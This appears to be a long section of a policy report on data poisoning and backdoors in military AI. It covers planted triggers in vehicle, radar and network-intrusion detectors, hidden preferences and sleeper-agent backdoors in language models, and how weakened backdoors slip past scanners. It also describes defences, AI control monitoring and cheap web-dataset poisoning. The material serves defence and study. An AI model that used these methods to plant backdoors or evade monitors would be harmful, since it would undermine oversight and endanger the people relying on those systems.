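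### Why detectors are harder to poison than classifiers

Liezenga and colleagues point out that an attacker has a wider choice of goals against a detector than against a classifier. A classifier labels a picture of one object, so the attacker can change only that label. A detector has to find each vehicle in a whole scene, draw a box around it and classify what is in the box. The attacker can aim for a wrong class, a misplaced box, many false detections or no detection at all. These differences also mean that methods developed for classifiers do not carry over directly to detectors.

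The position of the trigger probably matters too. In these attack tests the patch sat in the top left corner of the image, away from the vehicles. To learn the backdoor, a model had to link a pattern in one part of the image to the label of a vehicle in another, which was harder than learning that tanks are sometimes labelled as trucks. In *BadNets*, the sticker was on the stop sign itself, and the poisoned detector misread more than 90% of the marked signs. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and data. An adversary would in any case put the mark on the vehicle, because he cannot choose what appears in the corner of somebody else's photograph.

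An attacker can do more if he controls the training as well as the data. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors that hide an object from a detector when a natural trigger is in view. In tests of transfer learning, where a user adapts an existing model, the attack worked 78% of the time on average against the CenterNet detector. Ma and colleagues also report that an attacker who runs the training can overcome difficulties faced by one who only supplies data, without poisoning a larger share of it. For an army, a detector from an untrustworthy supplier is therefore a more serious danger than a few poisoned images in its own collection.

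### Radar images

Armies also use synthetic aperture radar to look for vehicles. A moving sensor combines many radar echoes into one detailed image. The radar works at night and through vegetation, but its images are grey, cluttered and hard to read. RAND's Zhang and colleagues doubt that a layperson could use them to tell one vehicle from another. False labels should therefore be harder to catch than in ordinary photographs, because only trained analysts can check them.

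Most public research uses MSTAR, a collection of images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in the 1990s. Each small image shows a single vehicle, cropped and centred, from one of ten classes. Neural networks classify more than 99% of the images correctly, and Zhang and colleagues regard the task as relatively easy. A backdoor that works on an MSTAR classifier might therefore do much worse on a detector that has to search a whole landscape.

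Researchers are still developing such backdoors. *CMo-IABA* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026), published in a peer-reviewed journal in July, presents a design for radar image classifiers and describes the attack as invisible and adaptive. An invisible pattern is useful to someone who can edit image files, since a person looking through the dataset would see nothing odd. It is much less useful in the field, where an adversary would have to shape the radar echo from his vehicle so that the same faint pattern appeared after the other side's computers turned the echo into an image.

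Research on evasion attacks has run into the same difficulty. *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, a Chinese review of attacks on radar target recognition, finds that existing techniques essentially alter two-dimensional images. Some newer ones account for how objects scatter radar waves, but the review calls these only "pseudo-physical" because they leave out how a radar actually forms an image. It proposes making attacks physical by changing how the target reflects radar or by transmitting a finely tuned jamming signal. A radar backdoor would need a similar method to deliver its trigger.

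A cruder trigger might be easier to deliver. Zhang and colleagues simulated the effect of corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that reflect radar straight back and appear as bright spots. They trained a detector on MSTAR vehicles pasted into larger radar scenes and scored it from 0 to 100 on how well it found vehicles and named them correctly. The detector scored 57 without reflectors, 32 with a reflector about 30 centimetres wide on each vehicle, and 57 with reflectors scattered at random. After the team retrained it on scenes with reflectors on the vehicles, it scored 56.

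This was an evasion attack, and the retraining defeated it. But it shows that a small, portable object can leave a strong mark in a radar image, as a physical trigger must. If somebody had already trained the detector to associate that mark with harmless vehicles, the attack would no longer depend on confusing it. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They also note that reflectors attract attention and might lead the other side to look more closely, using a camera or a human analyst.

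Joint training would give an attacker another way to poison a model. In federated learning, several organisations each train on their own data and share only the resulting changes to the model. Allies might like this because they would not have to hand over classified images, but they also could not inspect each other's images for poison. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) studies backdoors planted this way, using MSTAR and a collection of radar images of ships, and proposes a defence.

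### Network intrusion detection

The most successful attack on a task of military interest planted backdoors in software that looks for cyber attacks in network traffic. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) carried it out in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, mainly to test a way of finding and removing the backdoors. Several of the researchers work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, and they presented the paper at a military communications conference in Bath in May 2026.

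The experiment used about 1.9 million records from a simulated small business network, about 60,000 of them from simulated attacks. Each record summarises one exchange between computers. A small neural network with about 10,500 adjustable weights learned to classify the records as benign or malicious.

The trigger was an unusual value for "time to live", a counter in each packet of data that limits how many routers the packet can pass through. The highest value in any clean record was 64. Høyheim and colleagues set the value to 66 in 1% of the data, about 19,000 records, and relabelled the malicious ones as benign. In another version they also changed the lowest value recorded in each exchange.

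| Trigger | Malicious traffic recognised without trigger | Malicious traffic recognised with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One altered value | 91.3% | 5.2% |
| Two altered values | 90.9% | 0.0% |

Both backdoored models classified more than 99% of clean traffic correctly. Overall accuracy would have revealed little even with the trigger present, because nearly all the traffic was benign. When every record carried the one-value trigger, the first model missed almost every attack but still classified 97.8% of records correctly.

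This model's trigger was easier to learn than the one for TNO's vehicle detector, because a time to live of 66 never occurred in the clean data and was always labelled "benign" in the poisoned data. The attacker also writes his own packets, which gives him far more control over the trigger than he would have over paint seen by a distant camera. He would still need some knowledge of the network, because each router on the way lowers the time to live by one and the value has to be 66 when the software reads it.

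The attack's weak point is that it requires access to the training data, both to insert the trigger and to change the labels. Høyheim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a public site such as Kaggle, imitate the website of a genuine dataset, or bribe a company that labels data. They consider this plausible for armed forces because good labelled data are scarce, so a military security team may have to use public datasets. But they poisoned the data and trained the model themselves, using one synthetic dataset, and they acknowledge that a test with an outside attacker would be more realistic.

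### RAND's trials of hiding from AI

In a 2022 report for RAND, Zhang and colleagues found that many attacks designed to hide objects from AI were impractical. Parts of the report are relevant to poisoning, but its experiments test only evasion attacks on a finished model. In the scenario, one side, "Blue", searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted communications, while "Red" tries to keep it hidden. Red may change the object or the signal it sends out, but may not break into Blue's computers. Zhang and colleagues left out such break-ins because they would require a cyber attack, but this also excluded one of the main ways to reach a training archive.

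Zhang and colleagues began with a small classifier of everyday pictures that was 73% accurate. An attacker who knew everything about it could cut its accuracy to 8% by altering the pixels. One who knew neither its design nor its training data could still cut it to 18%. Among attackers who knew the design, access to the training data lowered accuracy by only another five percentage points. This suggests that someone who merely copies a training archive gains little for an evasion attack. Zhang and colleagues still advise the Pentagon to protect its data, and they warn that results will vary between models.

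The attack worked much less well outdoors. The team drove a Jeep through desert and brush while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They had designed the patches with complete knowledge of the three detectors. Adding the patches digitally had reduced detection to almost nothing, but in the real footage they confused the detectors only at low altitude. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer make out the patterns clearly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft watch, which rules out the method for moving vehicles.

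A painted backdoor trigger also has to be visible, but it can probably be smaller than a football field because it can be a plain shape instead of a detailed pattern. It still has to cover enough pixels, and the smallest patch in the TNO experiment was 10 pixels wide. In a satellite image with a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, that would be three metres across, almost the full width of a tank. In an image from a low-flying drone, at three centimetres per pixel, it would be 30 centimetres across.

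Repeated observation also weakens both kinds of attack. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if errors were independent, software fooled by a patch in 99% of video frames would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. A good tracking program could follow the vehicle from those detections. Likewise, a backdoor with the 52% success rate of the best TNO attack would fool a detector in five independent photographs of the same scene with a probability of 0.52^5, or about 4%. The true figure would be higher because real errors are not independent: a trigger that works in one frame will often work in the next.

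The experiment with speech best supports RAND's argument that ordinary deception is often the better choice. Zhang and colleagues tried to stop software from recognising the speakers in recordings of Mandarin Chinese:

| What they did to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% |
| Lowered the volume | 75% |
| Added a specially computed disturbance | 70% |
| Added ordinary static | 56% |
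| Reduced the sampling rate | 32% |

Only the computed disturbance required knowledge of an AI model, yet two of the three simple tricks did more harm. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the disturbance had been designed to fool transcription software instead of speaker recognition. Zhang and colleagues add that newer attacks on speech systems had worked over the air in quiet laboratories without inside knowledge, and might soon become practical.

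They make a similar case about radar. A transmitter that inserts false echoes can deceive both the software and the human analyst, so an adversary with one has little reason to target only the software. This is a strong objection to poisoning as well. An adversary who can hide a launcher under a net or put a decoy beside it may not want to spend years corrupting a dataset. Poisoning would be more attractive where concealment is difficult, such as for a long column of vehicles on an open road, or where the adversary expects the other side to act on the software's output before anyone looks at the image.

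In 2018, the Swedish Defence Research Agency made a classifier mistake a minivan for a Siberian husky after 15 rounds of small changes to a photograph, according to slides by Joel Brynsson. This earlier evasion demonstration also targeted a finished model, and it required direct access to the digital picture, which RAND assumed an enemy would lack.

In RAND's report, Zhang and colleagues expect Blue to need days or weeks to develop a fix for a discovered trick, then hours to install the new software and weeks to train staff. Before that, the attack could go unnoticed for an unpredictable time, probably longest when the software wrongly reports nothing. If these estimates also hold for backdoors, one that appeared on the first day of a war could keep working through the opening campaign, even against a competent defender.

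They suggest that combining sensors would help, because a patch that fools a camera does not affect radar. But they warn against relying on a simple majority vote among the sensors. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when two of its three kinds of sensor failed to identify her correctly at the same time.

### Who can reach the data

These results seem to conflict with the finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model, whatever the size of its training set. Part of the conflict arises because one figure is a count and the other is a percentage. The TNO dataset had 1,456 images, so the 20% poisoning rate that produced such weak results meant at most 291 poisoned images, close to the number of poisoned documents. Liezenga and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data. If they had added 100,000 correctly labelled images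 and kept the poison the same, the models would probably have stopped confusing ordinary tanks with trucks, but nobody knows whether the models would have learned to respond to the patch.

The larger difference is in access. An attacker loses little if an attempt to get a web page into a company's training data fails, but reaching a classified archive of drone footage takes an insider, a break-in, or influence over a supplier. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that for an attacker who has already broken in, an ordinary cyber attack on the AI system is often more practical than a mathematical one. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), on testing AI for the US Air Force, treats strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks of this kind.

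An intruder who wants an immediate effect would do better to disable the system. But poisoning can outlast the intrusion, because expelling the intruder does not change a model the army has already trained.

How much data an insider can poison depends on how the army divides the work. Suppose that 20 people label the 8,000 training photographs in the imaginary vehicle dataset, and one of them, who is corrupt, handles 400, or 5% of the total. That is more than he needs if a fixed number of examples is enough, as it was for language models, but far too few if the share matters, as the TNO results might suggest. The Norwegian experiment needed only 1%, but on a much simpler kind of data. Whether the number or the share matters is the most important open question about poisoning from inside, and researchers could answer it without secret material by repeating one attack on larger and larger collections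 of pictures.

An adversary who has no insider can still influence what the other side's sensors record. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that he might fix patches to vehicles or buildings that he expects the other side to record. But their attack also required false labels, which he cannot create just by marking objects. If he paints a white triangle on his tanks in peacetime, an honest analyst will still label the pictures "tank", and the model will learn that tanks sometimes have triangles. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong note that earlier backdoors with physical triggers all required the attacker to change labels, and they propose a method that does not. In principle, a marking that appeared only on harmless vehicles for years could create a false association without a single wrong label, much as adding hats to cat pictures did in the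 ImageNet experiment. The effect might well be weak, since a model that already recognises trucks easily gains little from another clue.

Closed military archives also give only partial protection, because developers who have too little data of their own use public datasets and ready-made models. Both the Dutch and the Norwegian researchers worry mainly about these datasets and models, which an outsider may have had years to tamper with.

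War would give the enemy more opportunity to poison the training data. Zhang and colleagues recommend retraining quickly on examples of the enemy's tricks, and note that an enemy who uses decoys gives Blue a dataset to train on. This is good advice against evasion, but it also means that the newest training data will consist of whatever the enemy has chosen to show, labelled in a hurry.

### Early warning

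None of these experiments used an early warning system. The Norwegian experiment comes closest, because attacks made up only about 3% of its records and were simulated, as they would have to be for a warning system. But its model was trained on tens of thousands of examples of attacks, and its attacker could send any packets. A state that wanted to blind a missile warning system would have to build its trigger into the launch itself, in a form that satellites or radars would record, and could not rehearse it without revealing it to the other side.

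## Tests of detection and repair

An army can check for poisoning when it collects data, while it trains a model, or once the model is finished. The largest test of such defences was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. From 2020, it gave research teams collections of models, some with backdoors and some without, and scored how well their software told the two apart. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because buyers often cannot see the training data, so there is less evidence on defences at the earlier stages.

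### Provenance records and signatures

Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of which data a developer used and where the data came from. A cryptographic signature makes such a record hard to falsify. Software reduces the dataset to a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single pixel or label. The person who approves the data combines the hash with a secret key to make the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

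A valid signature shows that nobody has changed a dataset since it was signed, but it does not show that the labels were correct. Suppose contractors finish labelling the 8,000 vehicle photographs on Monday and a supervisor signs the collection on Tuesday. If an intruder changes a label on Wednesday, the signature check will fail. But if a corrupt contractor labelled 400 launchers as trucks on Monday, the check will still succeed, however long the army keeps the data.

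If investigators later caught the contractor, the records would still help them remove everything he had labelled and find every model trained on it. They could do much less with a dataset downloaded from the internet, because its record often begins with the download. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and ready-made models that AI development relies on.

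### Screening the training data

The Dutch researchers who poisoned a military vehicle detector also built a screening tool, AutoDetect. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes well but unfamiliar patterns badly, so a colourful patch produces a cluster of errors. AutoDetect averages the errors within a small square that slides across the image, and flags the image if the highest average is unusually large compared with those from a set of clean photographs.

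Liezenga and colleagues tested AutoDetect on collections in which every image appeared twice, once clean and once with a patch 25 pixels wide. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on military vehicles and 0.965 and 0.970 on two collections of everyday photographs. An existing tool called PAD scored 0.902 on the military vehicles but only 0.633 and 0.725 on the others. Three methods designed to find defects in factory products did no better than chance on the one everyday collection they were tried on, probably because street scenes vary more than factory photographs.

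The number of false alarms depends on where the user sets the alarm level, so it can't be worked out from an AUC alone. Liezenga and colleagues also report that AutoDetect classified 95% of images correctly on one of the everyday collections. Half of those images were poisoned, so the percentage of poisoned images it missed and the percentage of clean images it wrongly flagged must add up to 10%. If each was 5%, and the same rates held for 8,000 photographs of which 80 were poisoned, AutoDetect would find 76 of the 80 and also flag 396 clean ones. That many false alarms is tolerable, because a person can look through all 472 flagged photographs in an afternoon.

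With its usual settings, AutoDetect does little better than chance on smaller patches, scoring 0.527 on patches 15 pixels wide and 0.503 on patches 10 pixels wide. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that patches this small could poison a model, although the smallest patch had the highest success rate in one set of their attack tests. A smaller sliding square helps if the defender guesses the patch size correctly, but the score for a 10-pixel patch still rose only to 0.632.

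AutoDetect also needs some photographs that the defender already trusts. For the military collection, 99 were enough, and a careful analyst could check that many by hand. AutoDetect is built to find patches, and its designers do not expect it to work on other kinds of poison. They did not test whether a detector trained on the screened data would be free of the backdoor.

Screening text can fail much more completely. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences against the hidden preferences they had passed from one language model to another. One defence flagged examples with unusual word counts, and another used a language model to look for suspicious themes. They gave some defences information that no real defender would have, such as the target of the attack and an explanation of exactly how it worked.

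The filters did well against more conventional attacks, and both the word counts and the language-model judge caught every example containing a planted trigger word. But none of the filters with reported detection rates caught more than 6% of the examples poisoned with hidden preferences. The basic versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean examples, so they did little more than remove examples at random. After the fully informed judge had filtered the data for a preference for the United Kingdom, the trained model still named that country in 56% of its answers, compared with 50% when a random tenth of the data was removed instead.

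Rewriting every answer with another model worked better than filtering, but not well enough to rely on. It cut the rate of preference for Stalin from 33% to 8%, but for Ronald Reagan only from 80% to 60%. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on examples of the poison itself. The classifier stopped the Stalin preference in one student model but left the other three preferences at 34% to 56%.

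Every example in these datasets was poisoned, so a filter that removed a few per cent left almost all of the poison in. No one tested whether human readers would notice a pattern across the examples. The result is still a serious warning for anyone who plans to protect a military language model by reading its training examples, because each example is harmless when read alone.

### Limiting the influence of a few examples

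A developer can also accept that some poison will get through and train the system to limit its effect. One method is to split the data into separate groups, train a model on each, and use the models' most common answer. A poisoned photograph falls into only one group, so it can change at most one model's answer.

If the 8,000 vehicle photographs are divided into 40 groups of 200 and one model is trained on each group, 34 models might call a vehicle a tank while 6 call it a truck. Thirteen poisoned photographs could change at most 13 votes, so "tank" would still win by at least 21 to 19. Fourteen could tie the vote. In general, if the winning answer leads by g votes, overturning it takes at least g/2 poisoned examples.

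The guarantee holds against any kind of poison, including clean-label poison and kinds that nobody has invented. But each model learns from only 200 photographs, so it will be less accurate than one trained on all 8,000. An attacker with 80 photographs could also reach every group, and the guarantee would then no longer hold. To withstand the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in language models, a developer would need a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 separately trained models.

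Randomised smoothing, which adds noise during training so that any small pattern has little effect, can offer similar guarantees. Reese and colleagues would like more such methods, because most defences rely on rules of thumb that an attacker can learn and evade.

### Searching a finished model

The TrojAI teams settled on two ways of examining a model whose training they had not seen. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters, usually with a classifier trained on many models known to be clean or poisoned. It is fast, but it became less effective as models grew larger. In trigger inversion, the scanner adjusts a small pattern until adding it to many ordinary inputs makes the model give one particular answer. If a very small pattern is enough, the model may have a backdoor, and the pattern may resemble the trigger.

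Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion probably the more successful of the two. The range of AUC scores they report for it, across three teams, was as follows:

| Type of model | Years | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 2020–2022 | 0.61–0.93 |
| Object detectors | 2022–2023 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Text classification and similar tasks | 2021–2022 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Detectors of malware's network traffic | 2024 | 0.71 |
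| Large language models | 2024 | 1.00 |

The object detectors most resemble a targeting system, and the scores for them are encouraging. The score of 0.71 is for a task much like that of the Norwegian intrusion detector, in which a backdoor had been easy to plant.

The teams also had to estimate the probability that each model was poisoned. TrojAI scored these estimates by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the scanner gave to the correct answer. Always answering "50%" would score 0.69. On the network-traffic models the scanner scored 0.65, only slightly better. In a 2020 round on image classifiers, a scanner with an AUC of 0.71 scored 6.19, much worse than always answering "50%", which means that it was often almost certain and wrong.

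Trigger inversion relies on the trigger being small and always the same, so it works poorly on triggers that vary or that resemble ordinary features of the data. Many scanners were also fitted too closely to the models in a particular round. They worked across different model designs but were extremely sensitive to how the models had been trained, for example to the learning rate. A foreign intelligence service would have no reason to train its backdoored model in the same way as the practice models.

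An attacker could also weaken a backdoor on purpose to get it past a scanner. In the language-model round, every backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time, and the best scanners from four teams separated clean and poisoned models perfectly. When the evaluators tried the same four scanners on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often, the score fell in the worst case to about the level of guessing. Twelve models are too few for firm conclusions, and in an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weak backdoors had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. But an adversary with a hundred marked vehicles might be content with a backdoor that made the other side's software miss half of them.

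### Scanning language models

The perfect scores for language models came partly from a scanner called BAIT, built by a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts. BAIT searches for the planted answer rather than the trigger, because there are far too many possible trigger phrases. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger has learned to link each word of that sentence strongly to the next. For every word in the vocabulary, BAIT adds that word to the end of several ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text each time. If it does, that text is probably the attacker's sentence.

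The backdoor detector BAIT achieved an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of which had backdoors. The AUC was 0.61 for five older methods that BAIT's designers had adapted to the task. Three of the language models were commercial ones from OpenAI, which the team could poison and query but not inspect internally.

The method relies on the backdoor producing a fixed sentence. An intelligence model that rates a foreign army's readiness slightly too low whenever a certain phrase appears would word this differently every time. The gibberish backdoors from the 250-document experiments and the preferences in Phantom Transfer had no fixed answer either. This helps explain why Reese and colleagues report perfect scores in one chapter but call large language models a "security crisis" in the summary. They also list models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas the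 programme covered only partly or not at all.

Asking a model questions is a cruder way to look for a leaning. Draganov and colleagues had one language model judge whether another's answers suggested that something was wrong. With direct questions, the judge flagged models with an always-active preference for Reagan in every test, but it also flagged the clean model in 30% of tests. Direct questions worked much less well on models whose preference depended on a trigger. An automated auditing tool called Petri barely distinguished either version from a clean model.

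### When most alarms are false

TrojAI's practice sets and the models used to test BAIT were about half poisoned. An army would expect far fewer of its own models to be. Suppose that it has 1,000 models, of which 5 are poisoned, and a scanner that detects 80% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 4% of clean ones. (All these figures are invented.)

The scanner finds 4 of the 5 poisoned models. It also flags 4% of the other 995, which is about 40. So the security staff receive 44 alarms, of which 4 are real, or about 9%. In symbols, if π is the share of models that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

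πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If half the models were poisoned, the same scanner's alarms would be right 95% of the time. A scanner can therefore score very well in a competition even if about ten out of eleven of its alarms in service are false.

A false alarm about a model is worse than one about a photograph, which an analyst can settle at a glance. Specialists may need weeks to clear a model, and meanwhile commanders must decide whether to keep using it. After a dozen false alarms, they might well stop withdrawing flagged models.

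Running a second scanner on the 44 flagged models would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would then flag about 3 of the 4 poisoned models and only 1 or 2 of the 40 clean ones. Reese and colleagues found that combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. But they also found that scanners often mistake the natural triggers in clean models for planted ones, so two scanners could easily flag the same clean model.

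An alarm about a natural trigger is still of some use to an army, because an enemy can exploit that trigger in much the same way as a planted one.

### Watching the model's internal activity

A defender can also examine a network's internal activity as it processes an input. TrojAI's evaluators trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell from the numbers in one layer of a language model whether a backdoor was about to take effect. Using the best layer for each backdoor, the probes achieved an average AUC of 0.935. The signal was usually clear by the fourth or fifth of 32 layers. The average AUC was highest, at 0.998, when the attacker had trained the model to give the planted answer immediately after the trigger. It fell to 0.865 when the answer could appear anywhere later in the text. The evaluators knew each trigger and used it to train the probes, so the method can monitor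 for a known backdoor but cannot yet discover an unknown one.

The Norwegian researchers' active-paths method needs less prior knowledge. In the kind of network they used, a node whose input is negative passes on nothing, so for any one record only some paths through the network carry a signal. Along those paths the calculation is a simple weighted sum. The contribution of feature j to the result for record i is

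φ_ij = β_ij · x_ij

where x_ij is the value of the feature and β_ij the weight that the active paths give it. Høyheim and colleagues calculated these contributions for every record that the model had classified as benign, and grouped together the records with similar patterns. Records that are benign for ordinary reasons should vary a good deal. Records that are "benign" only because of a trigger should all depend on the same feature in the same way.

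In the experiment with one altered value, the smaller of the two main groups held 3,233 records, all with the trigger. Only 3 records with the trigger ended up in the larger group. With two altered values, the smaller group held 3,143 records, again all with the trigger, but another 430, about 12% of all records with the trigger, ended up in the larger group with the clean traffic. The method may therefore be weaker against triggers spread over several features. Neither experiment included an unpoisoned model, so the results do not show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

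The method's main limitation is that the defender must have data in which the trigger appears. A security team that trained its own model on a poisoned dataset would have that data, but a buyer of a finished model would not. It also cannot distinguish a backdoored model from one that has simply learned to rely too heavily on one feature. An analyst has to notice, for example, that a packet's "time to live" is a strange reason to call traffic harmless.

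### Pruning and retraining

After finding the trigger, Høyheim and colleagues removed it by pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero. They cut only the connections that ran from the suspicious features into the network and that the trigger records used most. They did not need to retrain the network.

| Malicious traffic recognised | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| One-value trigger present | 5.2% | 90.9% |
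| Two-value trigger present | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| No trigger (one-value model) | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| No trigger (two-value model) | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The repair almost completely restored the detector. Its one small drawback appeared in the first experiment, where the false alarm rate on harmless traffic carrying the trigger value rose from 0.02% to 1.1%. But the network was small, and the trigger used features that otherwise hardly mattered. If a backdoor in a vehicle detector depended on the same parts of the network that recognise shapes, removing those parts would probably do more damage.

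TrojAI's results suggest as much. Its score for a repair, called fidelity, multiplies the share of the attack's success that the repair removes by the share of ordinary accuracy that it preserves:

fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before × ACC_after / ACC_before

ASR is the attack success rate and ACC the clean accuracy. For a model that was never poisoned, only the second part counts. One team compared three repairs on models that recognise street signs:

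| Repair | Attack success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy, poisoned models | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Refusing suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Their overall fidelity scores were 0.52, 0.79 and 0.94. The last column matters most to an army that cannot tell which of its models are poisoned and so treats them all. If it used simple pruning, it would ruin many healthy models to weaken a few backdoors.

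The best repair used a second network to compare the model's internal activity on a new image with its activity on 300 reference images. If the new activity looked wrong, the network adjusted it. The team had trained this network on 288 sign-reading models, half of them deliberately poisoned. Nobody has published a comparable library of military models. In a separate test, attacks succeeded 18% of the time when the reference images came from the right field and 29% when they came from a different one.

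Retraining can remove a backdoor that nobody has found. Selective amnesia first trains the model on randomly labelled examples until it can no longer do its original task or respond to the backdoor, then teaches it the task again from a small set of trusted data. Another method, attention distillation, fine-tunes the suspect model on a small set of clean inputs, using a second "teacher" model as a guide. According to Reese and colleagues, it neutralised backdoors with 5% of the clean training data. *Sleeper Agents*, the experiment with triggers such as dates, showed that ordinary safety training can leave a backdoor in place.

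The safest course is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on data known to be clean, but an army with enough such data might never have needed the suspect source. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a hidden flaw is still an unsolved problem, because the defender can't be sure after any repair that the flaw is entirely gone.

### What governments advise and what they require

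Most official texts on poisoned data are advice. In May 2025 the US cyber defence agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*. It treats maliciously modified data as one of three main risks and recommends tracking provenance, signing trusted versions of a dataset and controlling who can change it. The same year NIST, the American standards institute, revised its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which gives engineers and officials common names for the types of poisoning and describes known countermeasures and their weaknesses. Neither document is binding or sets a detection rate that a scanner must reach.

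Høyheim and colleagues point out that NATO's AI strategy includes a principle of reliability, which covers security and robustness. Each member has to work out how to test for reliability.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is a research programme of DARPA, a Pentagon agency. It is meant to create a team that attacks military AI systems as an enemy would, including through data poisoning. Such a team could provide independent testing, which most of the tests described here lack because the same researchers often planted the backdoor and then looked for it. But a research programme does not oblige anyone to submit a system for testing.

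The US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering data poisoning among other risks. The Pentagon must also build the framework into its contract rules. A supplier has to comply only once the requirement appears in its own contract.

Such a contract can require records, access controls and scans, but it can't usefully require a supplier to prove that a model has no backdoor. No existing test can show this, and some backdoor constructions have been proved undetectable by any efficient test. In 2026, Banerjee and Aarne still saw a need for concrete, voluntary technical guidance from NIST, and for exercises in which government teams try to break into AI developers' systems while private firms try to poison their models. They judged all the main lines of defence "significantly underdeveloped".

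### Working without the model

If neither scanning nor repair can guarantee a clean model, an army has to plan for one that fails in use. Banerjee and Aarne describe a similar approach, which they call AI control. Because nobody may ever be certain of a model's integrity, the aim is to detect and block harmful behaviour as it happens.

One inexpensive check on a targeting system is for analysts to review a random sample of the images it has labeled "civilian." Suppose a backdoor made the system mislabel launchers, so that 2% of these images showed one. If analysts reviewed 100 images a day, the probability that a day's sample would include at least one launcher is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The check would not prevent the first losses, but it could shorten a failure that might otherwise last for weeks.

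A second sensor or model can also contradict the first, provided its software comes from a different supplier and was trained on different data. The army then needs a rule for handling disagreements. The second opinion has no value if staff always accept the newer system's answer, but if every disagreement stops work, an enemy can cause delays by confusing just one system.

Staff also need to practise working at wartime pace without the software, which should preferably be switched off without warning. A headquarters that could process by hand only a fraction of the targets Maven handled each day in the Iran campaign would be under great pressure to keep using a model it no longer trusted. Commanders would do better to find out in an exercise how many targets their staff can process by hand, and to decide beforehand which targets come first and who has the authority to turn the system off.

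Switching off an early-warning model is dangerous because an attack might come while it is off. The fallback therefore has to run alongside the model all the time, as either a simpler detector with fixed rules or a separate team reading the raw sensor data. It will produce more false alarms and react more slowly than a good model, but a fault in the model's training data would not affect it.

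## Observed events: contaminated public data and data faults in fielded systems

Researchers planted nearly all the poison described so far. Outside the laboratory, people have put misleading material into public data that many models share, or shown that they could, but these events involved no weapons. Warning and weapon systems have also failed because of bad or unsuitable data, with no sign that anyone had tampered with it. Neither kind of event amounts to a case of poisoned military AI.

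### Part of a dataset for $60

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could do so. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which developers download the pictures themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million pictures, each with a caption. A website's owner can change a picture after the list is published, and if the owner stops paying for the domain name, anyone can buy it.

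Carlini and colleagues looked up the domain names in ten such datasets. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the pictures, depending on the dataset. Control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, would have cost no more than $60 a year. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domain names had lapsed, but $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of the pictures in COYO-700M on the day it came out.

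To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains listed in each dataset and recorded the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Each time, they sent back an error message instead of a picture.

The researchers tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions, so they chose pictures whose captions already contained the word they wanted and replaced 1,000 of them, or 0.00025% of the dataset. A model trained on this copy gave their chosen wrong answer for a particular image 60% of the time. Attacks intended to make a safety filter reject a particular image worked more than 90% of the time. The attacks poisoned a far smaller share of the data than the Dutch team needed for its vehicle detector, but their aim was much narrower. Each changed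 the model's answer for one image known in advance, which is of little use against an army whose cameras take a new picture every time.

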